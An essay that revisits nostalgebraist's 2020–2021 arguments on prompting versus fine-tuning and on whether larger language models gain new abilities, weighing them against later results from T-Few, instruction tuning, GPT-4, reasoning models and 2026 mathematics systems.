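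Part of the difference in size also came from the models' design. In the original thread, nostalgebraist suggested that a fine-tuned model like BERT or T5 could roughly compete with a GPT about a hundred times larger. On this view, GPT-3 showed how much larger a one-directional model must be to make up for its design.

### Food at the end of the maze

Nostalgebraist's deeper objection was that prompting is a bad way to find out what a model has learned. To test whether a mouse can solve a maze, a researcher puts food at the end, so that the mouse has a reason to solve it if it can. Nostalgebraist knew of no standard name for this kind of test and called it "ecological evaluation".

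Prompting, unlike fine-tuning, does not reward a model for answering correctly. Many of the texts a language model learns to continue contain mistakes, so the most likely continuation is sometimes a wrong answer. To predict ignorant writers well, a model must reproduce their errors where they would make them. Nostalgebraist therefore thought that prompting tends to show less, often vastly less, than a model could do in principle.

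One way to supply the missing reward would be to build the language model into a program that learns a game with written instructions, and see whether the program learns to use the model's knowledge. Another would be to fine-tune the model on labelled examples of the ability. A purist might object that fine-tuning could create the ability instead of revealing it. Nostalgebraist doubted that this mattered much, because researchers had obtained the benefits of full fine-tuning by adjusting only the bias terms, a small set of parameters, which in effect makes existing patterns more or less prominent.

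The draft describes an odd division among researchers. Those who used fine-tuning mostly worked with small models and didn't care about scaling, while those who did care about it mostly used prompts and often judged the results by whether a sample felt smart.

Nostalgebraist was right that a failed prompt is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. But when a prompt succeeds on thousands of new problems, as with GPT-3's three-digit sums, it shows that the model has the ability. It also matters to users whether they can get a model to do something by typing a sentence or only by assembling a dataset to fine-tune it.

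### How much a better prompt could do

Ordinary fine-tuning makes a separate copy of the model for each task, and each copy of a model of GPT-3's size would take up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. A single prompted model can serve every task, and nostalgebraist acknowledged that this saves storage. Brown and colleagues also wanted a model that could switch tasks as people do, for example by doing a sum in the middle of a long conversation. Some of the tasks they had in mind, such as criticising a short story, have no large set of correct answers to train on.

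Critics of the post also argued that the paper's prompts had understated GPT-3's ability. Their main example was WiC, where Matt Brockman had written the prompt that reportedly closed half the gap. He later published results for the original GPT-3, which OpenAI sold as Davinci, in *So It Turns Out that Davinci Has Always Been Able to Do...* (Brockman, 2023). His prompt contained ten examples, each giving the word's meaning in both sentences and then whether the meanings matched. GPT-3 then did the same for each new pair and scored 60%.

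Whether that is half the gap depends on which scores one compares. Brockman used WiC's development questions, while the best-known scores for GPT-3 and BERT-Large are for its test questions:

| WiC | Development questions | Test questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, the original paper's prompt | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| GPT-3, Brockman's prompt | 60% | not reported |
| BERT-Large, fine-tuned | 74.9% | 69.6% |

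A score of 60% closes about half of the gap to fine-tuning when measured against the test scores (10.6 of 20.2 points), but about a quarter when measured against the development scores (4.7 of 19.6 points). The development set has only 638 questions, so a difference of 4.7 points between two runs is less than two standard errors. The result shows that GPT-3 could beat guessing on WiC, since 60% is about five standard errors above 50%, but it is much weaker evidence that prompting could come close to fine-tuning.

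Brown and colleagues tried more than one wording for WiC, contrary to nostalgebraist's suggestion, but they apparently never tried having the model write out the meanings before answering.

Small changes in a prompt's wording can greatly affect a model's accuracy. *GPT Understands, Too* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from a test of factual recall, in which a small BERT model had to name the country where a place is located. The model got 31.4% right with the prompt "[X] is located in which country?" and 51.1% when "In" was added before the blank for the answer.

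This sensitivity supports both sides, because a bad score may be due to the prompt, but a user needs labelled data to find a good one. On RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the same paper compared four hand-written prompts whose accuracy ranged from 51% to 70%. A check on 32 questions could not identify the best prompt, which got 17 right, the same number as a prompt that was 13 points less accurate on the full set. This illustrates a disadvantage Nostalgebraist had pointed out, that users have to search for a prompt.

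### Prompting as a product

In June 2020, two weeks after the paper appeared, OpenAI announced that it would offer companies access to GPT-3 through an API, which lets other software send text to the model and receive a continuation.

OpenAI was slow to give people access to GPT-3. One early user waited eight months after applying to test its grasp of categories with a party game. *Making GPT-3 Generate 3 of a Kind* (2021), written on that user's first night of access, explains that "the essence of using the API is the 'Prompt'".

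This announcement "blindsided" nostalgebraist, who had earlier also dismissed GPT-2's zero-shot results as demonstrations nobody would want to use. On rereading the GPT-2 paper, nostalgebraist saw that it had presented those results seriously too. In the thread, nostalgebraist remained "bearish" on the approach even after learning of OpenAI's plans.

The forecast had assumed a user with a well-defined task, the skill to train a model and a few days to label data. Many of the API's customers had none of these, or wanted to try an idea before deciding whether it was worth building a dataset for. Without prompting, they often would not have used a language model at all. Still, OpenAI did not treat prompting as a complete replacement for fine-tuning, and in December 2021 it made GPT-3 fine-tuning generally available to its API customers.

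### Fine-tuning with 32 examples

One of prompting's main advantages in 2020 was that it needed few examples. That September, *It's Not Just Size That Matters* (Schick and Schütze, 2020) tested whether fine-tuning could work with as few. The paper used ALBERT, a Google model with 223 million parameters, and rewrote each task as a sentence with a blank. To classify a restaurant review, for example, the model would read the review followed by "It was ___" and choose between "great" and "terrible".

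Timo Schick and Hinrich Schütze fine-tuned several copies of ALBERT on 32 labelled examples per task, phrasing the examples differently for different copies. For most tasks, they then used these copies to label up to 20,000 more examples and trained a final model on those labels. Training took several hours on one GPU. The resulting system averaged 74.0 on SuperGLUE, or 75.4 with repeated rounds of labelling. GPT-3, with 785 times as many parameters, had scored 71.8.

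The result was evidence against the idea that learning from a few examples required enormous models. It was less clear evidence for fine-tuning over prompting, because the method also used thousands of unlabelled examples that GPT-3 never saw. Schick and Schütze reported similar performance without them, but when Liu, Zheng and colleagues reran the method without its additional techniques, it averaged 62.1% on RTE, compared with GPT-3's 72.9%. Fine-tuning on 32 examples also fell far short of fine-tuning on the full training sets, which had reached 89.3.

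On WiC, the small model scored 50.7%, no better than guessing. GPT-3's failure on that test had looked like a failure of prompting, but fine-tuning on only 32 examples failed in the same way. BERT-Large scored much better, probably in large part because it was fine-tuned on 6,000 examples.

### Prompts made of numbers

*GPT Understands, Too* introduced P-tuning, which nostalgebraist later accepted as the kind of evaluation the draft had asked for. A model converts each token of a prompt into a list of numbers before processing it. P-tuning replaces some of the prompt's words with lists that correspond to no real word. Training then adjusts these lists until the model gives the right answers, so the experimenter no longer has to guess the best wording.

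The researchers tested factual recall without changing the model's own parameters. Megatron-LM, with 11 billion parameters, got 23.1% of the facts right with hand-written prompts and 64.2% with P-tuning. This fits the claim that ordinary prompts fail to retrieve many of the facts stored in a model. But some of the gain may have come from training the prompt on other facts of the same kinds, which could have tuned it toward common answers.

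On seven of the SuperGLUE tests, the researchers adjusted the model's parameters along with the prompt and used the full training sets. These are average scores on the development questions:

| Method | GPT-2, 345 million parameters | BERT-Large, 335 million |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written prompt, no training | 47.3 | 45.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 63.1 | 72.5 |
| Fine-tuning with a hand-written prompt | 74.9 | 73.1 |
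| P-tuning | 75.6 | 74.6 |

GPT-2 looked much worse than BERT-Large with ordinary fine-tuning, and P-tuning removed the difference. The special lists of numbers contributed little here. In the table, fine-tuning with an ordinary written prompt had already added 11.8 points to GPT-2's score, and P-tuning added another 0.7. Phrasing the task as text to be continued greatly helped a model trained to continue text, even when there was plenty of training data. People arguing in 2020 had mostly left out the option of combining prompting with training.

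In a note added to the draft in November 2021, nostalgebraist withdrew the claim that no one knew what GPT models could do under a proper test, but knew of no such results for a model as large as GPT-3. Edward Hu and colleagues at Microsoft had published some that June, in the paper that introduced LoRA, a method that fine-tunes a model by training a small set of additional parameters. GPT-3 scored 69.0% on RTE with few-shot prompting and 85.4% after fine-tuning. On MNLI, a larger test of the same kind, its score rose from 40.6% to 89.5%.

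This is the most direct evidence on the 2020 question because it compares prompting and fine-tuning on the same model. Nostalgebraist had guessed that a fine-tuned model of GPT-3's size would beat the prompted one by even more than the smaller fine-tuned models did. On these two tests, GPT-3 already had, or could quickly gain, far more ability than its few-shot scores suggested.

### Cheaper after twenty questions

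By 2022, small additions like LoRA's had also weakened the argument that fine-tuning needs a separate model for every task. Liu, Tam and colleagues developed T-Few, a recipe they applied unchanged to every new task, in *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (2022). It multiplies some of the signals inside an 11-billion-parameter model by learned numbers and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The numbers for one task take up 4.2 megabytes, so those for 10,000 tasks take up about as much space as the model. One copy of the model can answer questions from different tasks in the same batch.

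On nine tests that the underlying model had not trained on, T-Few reached 72.4%, against 66.6% for GPT-3 with the same number of examples, usually between 20 and 70. It was also far cheaper to run. In a typical test, GPT-3 had to read 41 examples of 98 tokens each before a question of 103 tokens, or about 4,100 tokens in total. At two operations per parameter per token, that comes to:

2 × 175 billion × 4,121 ≈ 1.4 × 10^15 operations

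T-Few read only the question. Each token passes through about half of its underlying model, so the cost was:

11 billion × 103 ≈ 1.1 × 10^12 operations

GPT-3 needed more than a thousand times as many operations as T-Few to answer a question. Storing and reusing GPT-3's work on the examples would cut its operations by a factor of about 41, but it would still need some 30 times as many as T-Few. Training T-Few on a task took 2.7 × 10^16 operations, about as many as GPT-3 needed to answer 20 questions. The training took half an hour on one chip and cost about $2.

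Liu, Tam and colleagues then applied the recipe to RAFT, a set of 11 classification tasks chosen to resemble real work, with 50 training examples each. T-Few scored 75.8%, people 73.5% and GPT-3 62.7%. All these tests had a fixed list of possible answers, and the researchers left summaries and other free writing for later. On tasks of this kind, nostalgebraist's cost argument had held up very well, and even the estimate of a few days of labelling had proved too high.

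### Fine-tuned once, then prompted

T-Few started from T0, an 11-billion-parameter model that other researchers had already fine-tuned on many tasks, each phrased as a written prompt. This training, called instruction tuning, is done once so that the model can follow instructions for new tasks. With no examples, T0 scored 66.9% on the nine tests in the T-Few paper, about the same as GPT-3, which was given examples and has sixteen times as many parameters.

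A Google team had reported a similar result in 2021 with FLAN. They fine-tuned a model with 137 billion parameters on more than 60 datasets rewritten as instructions, then tested it on kinds of task they had kept out of the training. With no examples in the prompt, FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when GPT-3 had none either, and on several, including ANLI and RTE, even when GPT-3 was given examples. But the same training made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unfamiliar tasks.

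OpenAI took this further in 2022 with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained on requests like those its API customers sent. Contractors wrote good answers for the model to imitate, then ranked its outputs, and OpenAI used the rankings to train it with reinforcement learning. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. When the full-sized InstructGPT was compared with GPT-3 given a few-shot prompt, people preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time.

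Instruction tuning combined fine-tuning and prompting, which nostalgebraist and the post's critics had treated as alternatives. In 2020, a user could either fine-tune a model for one task or prompt a model that had only learned to continue text. After 2022, the developer fine-tuned the model once for everybody, and the user wrote the prompt. Nostalgebraist correctly argued that a model needs further training to show what it can do, but mistakenly expected that each user would have to provide it for each task. Plain-language requests did work, as OpenAI had hoped, but only after OpenAI had fine-tuned the model on a great deal of labelled data.

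Instruction tuning also partly meets the demand for ecological evaluation. It trains a model to give good answers, so prompting that model is a fairer test of ability than prompting GPT-3 was. The test is less useful for settling the original argument, because a good score no longer shows what pre-training alone achieved.

The way a prompt was written still affected scores. On WiC, Brockman found that text-davinci-003, one of OpenAI's later versions of GPT-3, scored 67% to 69% with examples and 61% with none. Its immediate predecessor scored 65% with the examples formatted as computer code and 39%, well below chance, with them formatted as plain text. He warned that the questions might have been in the later models' training data.

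### GPT-4 against the specialists

dxu had argued that the level of GPT-3's few-shot scores mattered less than what they implied about larger models. GPT-4 provided a good test of this in March 2023. OpenAI's technical report compared its few-shot scores with the best published results, including those of systems tuned for a single benchmark:

| Test | GPT-3, few-shot (2020) | Best tuned system, 2020 | GPT-4, few-shot (2023) | Best tuned system, 2023 |
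|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag: likeliest continuation of a description | 79.3% | 85.6% | 95.3% | 85.6% |
| ARC Challenge: harder school science | 51.5% | 78.5% | 96.3% | 86.5% |
| DROP: counting and calculating from a passage | 36.5 | 89.1 | 80.9 | 88.4 |

In three years, prompted models went from 27 points behind the best fine-tuned systems on ARC to almost 10 points ahead. On DROP, the fine-tuned systems were still ahead, but their lead had shrunk from 53 points to less than 8. The figures for the best systems are the ones OpenAI cited at the time, which is why the DROP figure is slightly lower in 2023.

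This supports dxu on what mattered to most users, who could now get better answers from a prompted general model than from a smaller one fine-tuned for the task. It doesn't show that prompting a model had become as good as fine-tuning the same model. The fine-tuned models were much smaller than GPT-4 is generally thought to be, and nobody had published a score for GPT-4 fine-tuned on ARC.

### The same model, prompted and fine-tuned

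Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, made that comparison with Gemma 2, a family of downloadable Google models. They used 23 tasks from BIG-bench that language models had found difficult in 2022. These are the average scores for the version with 27 billion parameters:

| Method | 30 examples | About 150 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | 64.6% | 64.2% |
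| Fine-tuning | 62.6% | 72.6% |
| Fine-tuning on prompts that contain examples | 72.3% | 81.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, examples in the prompt | 72.8% | 76.6% |

Prompting Gemma worked slightly better than ordinary fine-tuning with 30 examples, but with about 150, fine-tuning led by more than eight points. Having more examples available for the prompt didn't improve Gemma's results. A few days of labelling would easily produce 150 examples, so nostalgebraist's practical advice still worked for this model five years later. But Gemini 1.5 Pro, a stronger Google model, beat the ordinarily fine-tuned Gemma without any training on the tasks, and someone choosing between prompting and fine-tuning can often choose a better model too.

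Combining prompting and fine-tuning gave the best results. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma on prompts that contained solved examples, and gave it examples again during testing. With about 150 examples, this beat the prompted Gemini by five points. The prompts contained no written instructions, which probably put prompting at some disadvantage. On an easier set of 11 language tasks with at most 100 examples each, prompting and fine-tuning both scored about 82.5%, and the combination scored 86.4%.

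### Skills in the parameters, facts in the prompt

Models can often reason more flexibly about information in their prompt than about information from fine-tuning, an advantage of prompting that nostalgebraist did not anticipate. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) either fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on invented facts or put the documents containing them in its prompt. Many of the facts used nonsense words, so the model could not have known them already.

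One test used descriptions of fictional celebrities that always put the name first, such as a sentence saying that Daphne Barrington directed a certain film. The model then had to choose the right name when given a description of the film's director. It was almost always right when the original descriptions were in its prompt. After fine-tuning on them, its accuracy was close to zero, because it tended to choose names that had appeared as answers in training. Prompting also did better when the model had to combine two statements, such as "all glon are yomp" and "all troff are glon."

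Prompting's advantage was smaller when the facts formed a larger, consistent system, and neither method did well when the model knew only which category something belonged to and had to infer the rest. Fine-tuning improved greatly when the researchers had a model read the documents and write out reversals and other inferences, then added these to the training data. In many cases it then matched or beat prompting. This approach also combines the two methods, because a prompt produces some of the data used for fine-tuning.

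These results cast some doubt on the idea that fine-tuning is the reliable way to see what a model can do. Gemini could reverse a statement, but anyone who tested it only after fine-tuning it on the celebrity facts would have concluded that it couldn't. However, the experiments taught the model new facts, while nostalgebraist was mainly concerned with drawing out what a model had already learned.

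*Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) points to a similar division. It reports an attempt to write facts into the parameters of current models while they were in use. The models picked up the format of the facts, but their reasoning broke down however small the update. When the researchers instead trained a small set of additional parameters to reproduce a behaviour, the model did as well as it did with the relevant text in its prompt, and it could still reason. They tried only one training recipe, so a better one might store facts successfully.

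Fine-tuning a model for one task can also make it worse at learning other tasks from its prompt. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* (2026) cites several experiments that found this trade-off and analyses how it arises in a simplified transformer. It also notes that, when examples are limited, a fine-tuned model can do better on its own task with no examples in its prompt than a prompted model does with a few. Fine-tuning therefore suits a company that asks a model the same kind of question millions of times, but it is a poor choice for someone who wants one assistant for everything, which is how most people now use language models.

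## Whether larger models gained new abilities or only made fewer errors

In July 2021 nostalgebraist wrote a long essay, *larger language models may disappoint you*, but never finished it. It came out as a draft that November, with a note that nostalgebraist no longer fully endorsed every claim. Nostalgebraist felt caught between many people on LessWrong, who seemed too impressed by the prospect of larger models, and many people elsewhere, who had seen a sudden leap in what machines could do and were unimpressed.

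The essay breaks the enthusiasts' case into four steps, and nostalgebraist accepted the first three: the loss will keep falling, it may fall until only the true randomness of text is left, and such a model could write a textbook on advanced geometry or play every part in a debate between leading economists. The fourth step is that each affordable increase in scale makes models smarter by enough to matter. The enthusiasts cited GPT-3 as evidence for this step, but nostalgebraist thought its improvement over GPT-2 was mostly that it made fewer mistakes.

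In notes for an unwritten last section, nostalgebraist borrowed an idea from Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan about how progress could stall. Text might vary a great deal in some respects and only slightly, though importantly, in many others, like a pancake that is wide but thin. A model would first learn the wide part, and the loss would fall steadily. Further gains would then have to come from the thin part and could be much slower. Nostalgebraist suspected, without measurements to support it, that many of the abilities people associate with general intelligence might be found in the thin part.

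### Early, weak and everywhere

Nostalgebraist thought most of the recent progress had come with the smallest of the new models, such as BERT and the smallest GPT-2, and that making them larger served mainly to "de-noise" what they could already do. On this view, a larger model would use the same strengths more reliably but gain no fundamentally new ones.

The argument that larger models only made fewer errors starts from the training loss. Because the loss is logarithmic, a model gains most by fixing its worst predictions. Raising the probability of the right token from 1% to 2% lowers the loss on that token by 0.69, as much as raising it from 50% to 100%. Training therefore favours a model that is passable at everything over one that is excellent at a few things. As models grow, the extra capacity should go first to whatever they do worst, so each ability should appear early in a weak form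 and then improve gradually.

This leaves out how often each kind of text occurs and how hard it is to learn. Training lowers the average loss, so a skill that affects one token in a million hardly changes the average, however bad the predictions for that token are. For this reason, Gwern thought models would learn reasoning late in training, since it so rarely helps them predict text. Nostalgebraist knew of one ability that had appeared suddenly, GPT-3's arithmetic, and could not explain it when writing the draft.

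Nostalgebraist also argued from experience, having replaced the model behind the Tumblr bot three times, going from 774 million parameters to 1.5 billion, 2.7 billion and 6.1 billion. Each change was almost imperceptible. After all three, the bot did seem a little smarter, but nostalgebraist couldn't name anything it had learned to do. It only took longer to stop making sense. By then the bot had written more than 80,000 posts, and few people had read as much of this kind of text as nostalgebraist. But GPT-3 was nearly thirty times larger than the bot's largest model, and nostalgebraist had only "played with" it through OpenAI's API.

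In the notes, nostalgebraist also suggests that other people saw a bigger change because people have a "wow moment" with the first GPT model they meet and attribute it to that model's size. Someone who had missed GPT-2 would be impressed by many things in GPT-3 that GPT-2 could already do. This bias is plausible. A blind comparison of samples from the two models would have tested it, but nostalgebraist didn't run one.

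### The list of presidents

A late-2020 OpenAI paper on scaling described what looked like stages of learning. When the researchers asked models to name the first and second US presidents, very small models didn't seem to understand the question. Somewhat larger ones answered "George Washington" both times, and only models with about 3 billion parameters got the order right. Nostalgebraist felt "kind of offended on behalf of smaller ones", having seen models with under a billion parameters discuss much more obscure subjects accurately.

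Nostalgebraist gave the four sizes of GPT-2 and the four models in OpenAI's API a list of all the presidents and their dates in office, from Washington to Trump. For each entry, nostalgebraist recorded the probability the model gave to the first token of the next president's name and that token's rank among the model's guesses. The smaller models gave low probabilities to the right answers, but often ranked them in their top ten. On this evidence, a test that counted only a model's first guess would miss knowledge the smaller models already had.

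The top-ten measure is easy to do well on, though, because the first token of each entry is usually the president's first name, and those names repeat. James, John, William, George, Andrew and Franklin cover 19 of the 45 presidencies on the list. A model that had only detected that the list consisted of American men's names could therefore do quite well with ten guesses. Ranks for the surnames would be more convincing.

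The two experiments also tested different skills. Continuing a familiar list requires remembering what comes next, while answering a question about the second president also requires connecting the word "second" to a place in the list. A small model could reproduce the list in order but be unable to use that order to answer the question.

### Sorting five numbers

The blogger janus, whose translation experiment nostalgebraist had praised, replied at length in the comments. Janus was an enthusiast about scaling but agreed that GPT-3's skills were strangely disconnected, and reported how often it could put five whole numbers in order:

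| Prompt | Correct |
|---|---|
| A description of the task in ordinary language, no examples | 28% |
| Ten solved examples | 50% |
| No examples, in the style of Python documentation and code | 76% |

A random ordering of five different numbers has a 1 in 120 (0.8%) chance of being correct, so GPT-3 could sort to some extent with every prompt. The Python prompt gave it no further information about how to sort. Janus concluded that GPT-3 had learned to sort but often failed to use what it had learned.

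Nostalgebraist, however, thought GPT-3 probably contained nothing like a sorting procedure, because a procedure would work in any setting and GPT-3 could sort only with some styles of prompt. On this view, GPT-3 had compressed memories of many programming tutorials, and blending them usually gave the right order for a short list of small numbers.

Janus didn't report how many lists the test contained, or whether GPT-3 did worse with longer lists and larger numbers, which would have helped decide between the two explanations. Either way, the result is a problem for any simple comparison of model sizes. Someone who tried only the first prompt on GPT-3 and only the last on a later model could report a large new ability when most of the difference came from the wording. Gwern repeated a favorite maxim about this in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*: "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge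 but not the absence".

### When fewer errors become an ability

Janus also raised an objection that nostalgebraist had not considered. Small gains on each token compound over a long answer, as they did in GPT-3's strictly graded arithmetic tests. If one bad token ruins a 100-token task, a model that gets each token right 90% of the time will almost never finish it, while one that gets each right 99.9% of the time will succeed about 90% of the time. Merely making fewer errors can therefore turn a practically impossible task into a routine one. Janus and some collaborators had seen this in mathematics, where larger models improved dramatically at solving problems in several steps but only gradually at solving them in one.

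Nostalgebraist replied that writing ordinary text also takes many steps, yet its quality had improved smoothly. This is partly because an odd word choice rarely ruins a text, and partly because most tokens are so easy that even small models nearly always get them right. Improvement would be dramatic only when increasing a model's size moved its reliability on a task through a particular range. Nostalgebraist thought this might explain the arithmetic results, if GPT-3 had to carry out several steps inside its layers before writing an answer.

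When another reader asked whether any model must at some point gain an ability for the first time, nostalgebraist answered that an apparent switch from lacking an ability to having it is almost always "an artifact of the map". On this view, models go from chance to 1% better than chance, then 2%, and people pick a point on that slope and say the ability appeared there.

Kwa, West and colleagues at the evaluation group METR later measured something close to what janus described. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), they timed skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then gave the same tasks to models. GPT-3 succeeded half the time on tasks that took people about nine seconds, GPT-4 on tasks that took about five minutes, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on tasks that took about an hour.

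If a model has the same risk of failing in each minute's worth of work, the tasks it finishes 80% of the time should be about a third as long as those it finishes half the time (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32). For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that predicts 19 minutes, and the measured figure was 15. Slips that build up over time could therefore account for most of its failures on longer tasks, as nostalgebraist would expect. But few people would describe the change as a reduction in noise, because a program that can do an hour of a programmer's work is useful in ways that one limited to nine seconds isn't.

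### The forecasts

The essay contains several forecasts that later models can test, and so does Gwern's *The Scaling Hypothesis*:

| Forecast | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nostalgebraist: larger models will automate the routine language tasks that GPT-3 could almost do | Mostly right |
| Nostalgebraist: they won't be smart in any way that GPT-3, or even GPT-2, was not | Doubtful for GPT-4, wrong for later systems |
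| Nostalgebraist: they will be weak at abstract reasoning compared with their other abilities, and little will come of it | Right about GPT-4, wrong from 2024 |
| Nostalgebraist: they might end up as parts of an AGI | Still open |
| Gwern: models with trillions of parameters are possible and useful | Right, though he was thinking of a different design |
| Gwern: Winogrande and many similar tests will fall by 10 trillion parameters | Unclear, because developers stopped publishing model sizes |

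GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first big test. OpenAI's announcement could be read as supporting both sides. It said that the difference from GPT-3.5 "can be subtle" in casual conversation but showed once a task became complex enough. GPT-4's exam results were much as nostalgebraist had expected. According to OpenAI's technical report, it scored in the top 1% on a biology olympiad and got 700 out of 800 in the mathematics part of the SAT, the American college admissions test. But on the AMC 10, a school mathematics competition that rewards ingenuity more than practice, it got 30 points out of 150, less than the 37.5 a student would get for leaving every question blank.

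The same report gives GPT-4 a score of 87.5% on Winogrande. GPT-3 had scored 77.7%, and people score about 94%, so GPT-4 closed roughly 60% of the gap between GPT-3 and people. That fits Gwern's forecast, but OpenAI did not reveal how many parameters GPT-4 had. Epoch AI estimated that training GPT-4 took about 70 times as much computation as training GPT-3, somewhat less than the 100 to 1,000 times that Gwern had imagined for a GPT-4.

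Trillion-parameter models did turn out to be useful. The Chinese company Moonshot released one, Kimi K2, for download in 2025, but it uses only about 32 billion of its parameters for each token. Gwern had extrapolated from models that use all their parameters for every token.

Nostalgebraist's forecast about reasoning proved wrong soon after GPT-4's release. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model trained to work through a problem in writing before it answers. On the 2024 AIME, a school mathematics competition much harder than the AMC 10, GPT-4o (a later version of GPT-4) solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74%. In July 2025 models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

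The 2026 results went far beyond school competitions. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. The best score had been about 5% when that tier launched in July 2025. In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems. Mowshowitz wrote in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. A LessWrong analysis, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, more than in the previous 33 years.

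It's hard to maintain that language models have developed little abstract reasoning, or that they are smart only in ways that GPT-2 was. The claim that larger models only make fewer errors can be tested only where the small model succeeds at a measurable rate, as in the presidents experiment, and nobody would expect that of GPT-2 on FrontierMath. GPT-2 does give some probability to every possible text, including every correct proof, so it could produce by luck anything a larger model can. But if success by luck counts as an ability, no result could count against the claim.

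### How much of this was scale

Nostalgebraist's essay was about making language models larger, but OpenAI did much more than that between GPT-3 and o1. After instruction tuning, it used reinforcement learning to reward the models for right answers. The models also wrote much more before answering, and some could run programs or search the web. The essay could therefore be right about the effects of scale even if it was wrong about what later systems would do.

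GPT-4.5 provides the best evidence on this. OpenAI released it in February 2025 as its largest model so far, without the training in step-by-step reasoning that o1 had received. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, estimated that it had taken about ten times as much pre-training computation as GPT-4. OpenAI published its scores beside those of GPT-4o and o3-mini, a small reasoning model that cost about a seventieth as much per token of input:

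| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini (high effort) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024: competition mathematics | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| GPQA: graduate-level science | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| SimpleQA: obscure facts | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15.0% |

GPT-4.5 did better than GPT-4o on all four tests, with the largest gains on facts and mathematics. But in mathematics and programming, the small model with reasoning training scored far higher than GPT-4.5. Size had a clear advantage only on facts. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because GPT-4.5 also benefited from newer data and methods, but reasoning training evidently did more than size for the skill nostalgebraist had expected to stay weak.

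Karpathy's first impression of GPT-4.5 closely resembled nostalgebraist's experience with the bot. He wrote that "everything is a little bit better", but that the improvements were hard to point to. The machine-learning author Andriy Burkov, quoted on Simon Willison's blog (2025), was harsher. He wrote in April 2025 that GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 4 had shown that size "no longer provides benefits" unless a developer also trains the model to reason. His claim is too strong, since GPT-4.5 solved four times as many AIME problems as GPT-4o.

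Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a better description in December 2024, in another passage that Willison quoted. He agreed that larger models were gaining less on hard tests than their predecessors had, but he thought scaling was continuing if people also counted the computation a trained model uses to work on an answer.

OpenAI's o1 solved 74% of AIME problems with one attempt at each, 83% when it made 64 attempts and gave the most common answer, and 93% when a scoring program ranked 1,000 attempts. The model was the same each time, so the gains came from the extra computation. Tools also helped OpenAI's o4-mini, which solved 92.7% of the 2025 AIME problems without them and 99.5% when it could run Python code.

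In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that reinforcement learning alone raised a pre-trained model's AIME score from 15.6% to 71.0%, with no change in the model's size. The model also learned to write much longer answers, so the gain combines the effects of the training and of the extra computation per question.

Reinforcement learning may also mostly reduce errors rather than add abilities. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after such training, with up to several hundred attempts at each problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models solved more problems when given many. The original models could therefore already find nearly every solution the trained models found, though less often. Nostalgebraist had described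 the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 in the same way.

But *ProRL* (2025), from a group at Nvidia, found an exception. The group trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for much longer and on more varied tasks, and it learned to solve some problems that the original had failed in every attempt. The amount and variety of training seem to matter, and leading companies now train on a far larger scale than either group did, so the 2025 results can't settle whether the models that solved open problems in 2026 had only become more reliable at something their pre-trained versions could already do.

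DeepSeek also found that a small model can hold more reasoning ability than it gains from reinforcement learning alone. A 32-billion-parameter model scored 47% on the AIME after reinforcement learning, but 72.6% when DeepSeek trained it on solutions generated by a much larger DeepSeek model. Nostalgebraist had long suspected that people underrated small models, and this is good evidence for that, although the solutions came from a large one.

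No one has published a full account of what drove progress in the 2026 systems. The closest is Ivanov's estimate that about half of the recent progress in downloadable reasoning models came without any fall in pre-training loss. On that estimate, scale and better pre-training still played a major part.

### The critic inside the text

Nostalgebraist's reason for expecting weak reasoning was more specific than the forecast, and it has held up better. In the exchange with janus, nostalgebraist described thinking as a game between a "babbler", which produces fluent arguments as GPT does, and a "critic", which rejects most of them. In this account, GPT had only the babbler, so when an argument started to go wrong, the bad sentences became part of its input and it continued in the same vein.

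Janus agreed that mistakes were especially damaging to GPT-3 because it couldn't take them back. But janus reasoned aloud fluently without planning much or rejecting many ideas, and thought any model that could reason as well in one pass was the seed of a general intelligence.

Nostalgebraist expected that a critic would work better as part of a larger program around the language model, because a transformer seemed badly suited to searching and backtracking. Reasoning models need something like a critic, but developers found that they could train the language model itself to do the job. Models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1 write an attempt, check it for errors and start again if they find any, all in one stream of text. Nostalgebraist was right about what GPT-3 lacked but overestimated how hard it would be for a transformer to acquire it.

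### Are the failures still strange?

Nostalgebraist also predicted that larger models would write for longer before making a senseless mistake, but that their mistakes would be just as senseless. For example, the dead Dumbledore would come back to life "a little less often" in GPT-4's stories. One reader found such lapses less alien than nostalgebraist did and compared them to dreams or to what people say after a seizure.

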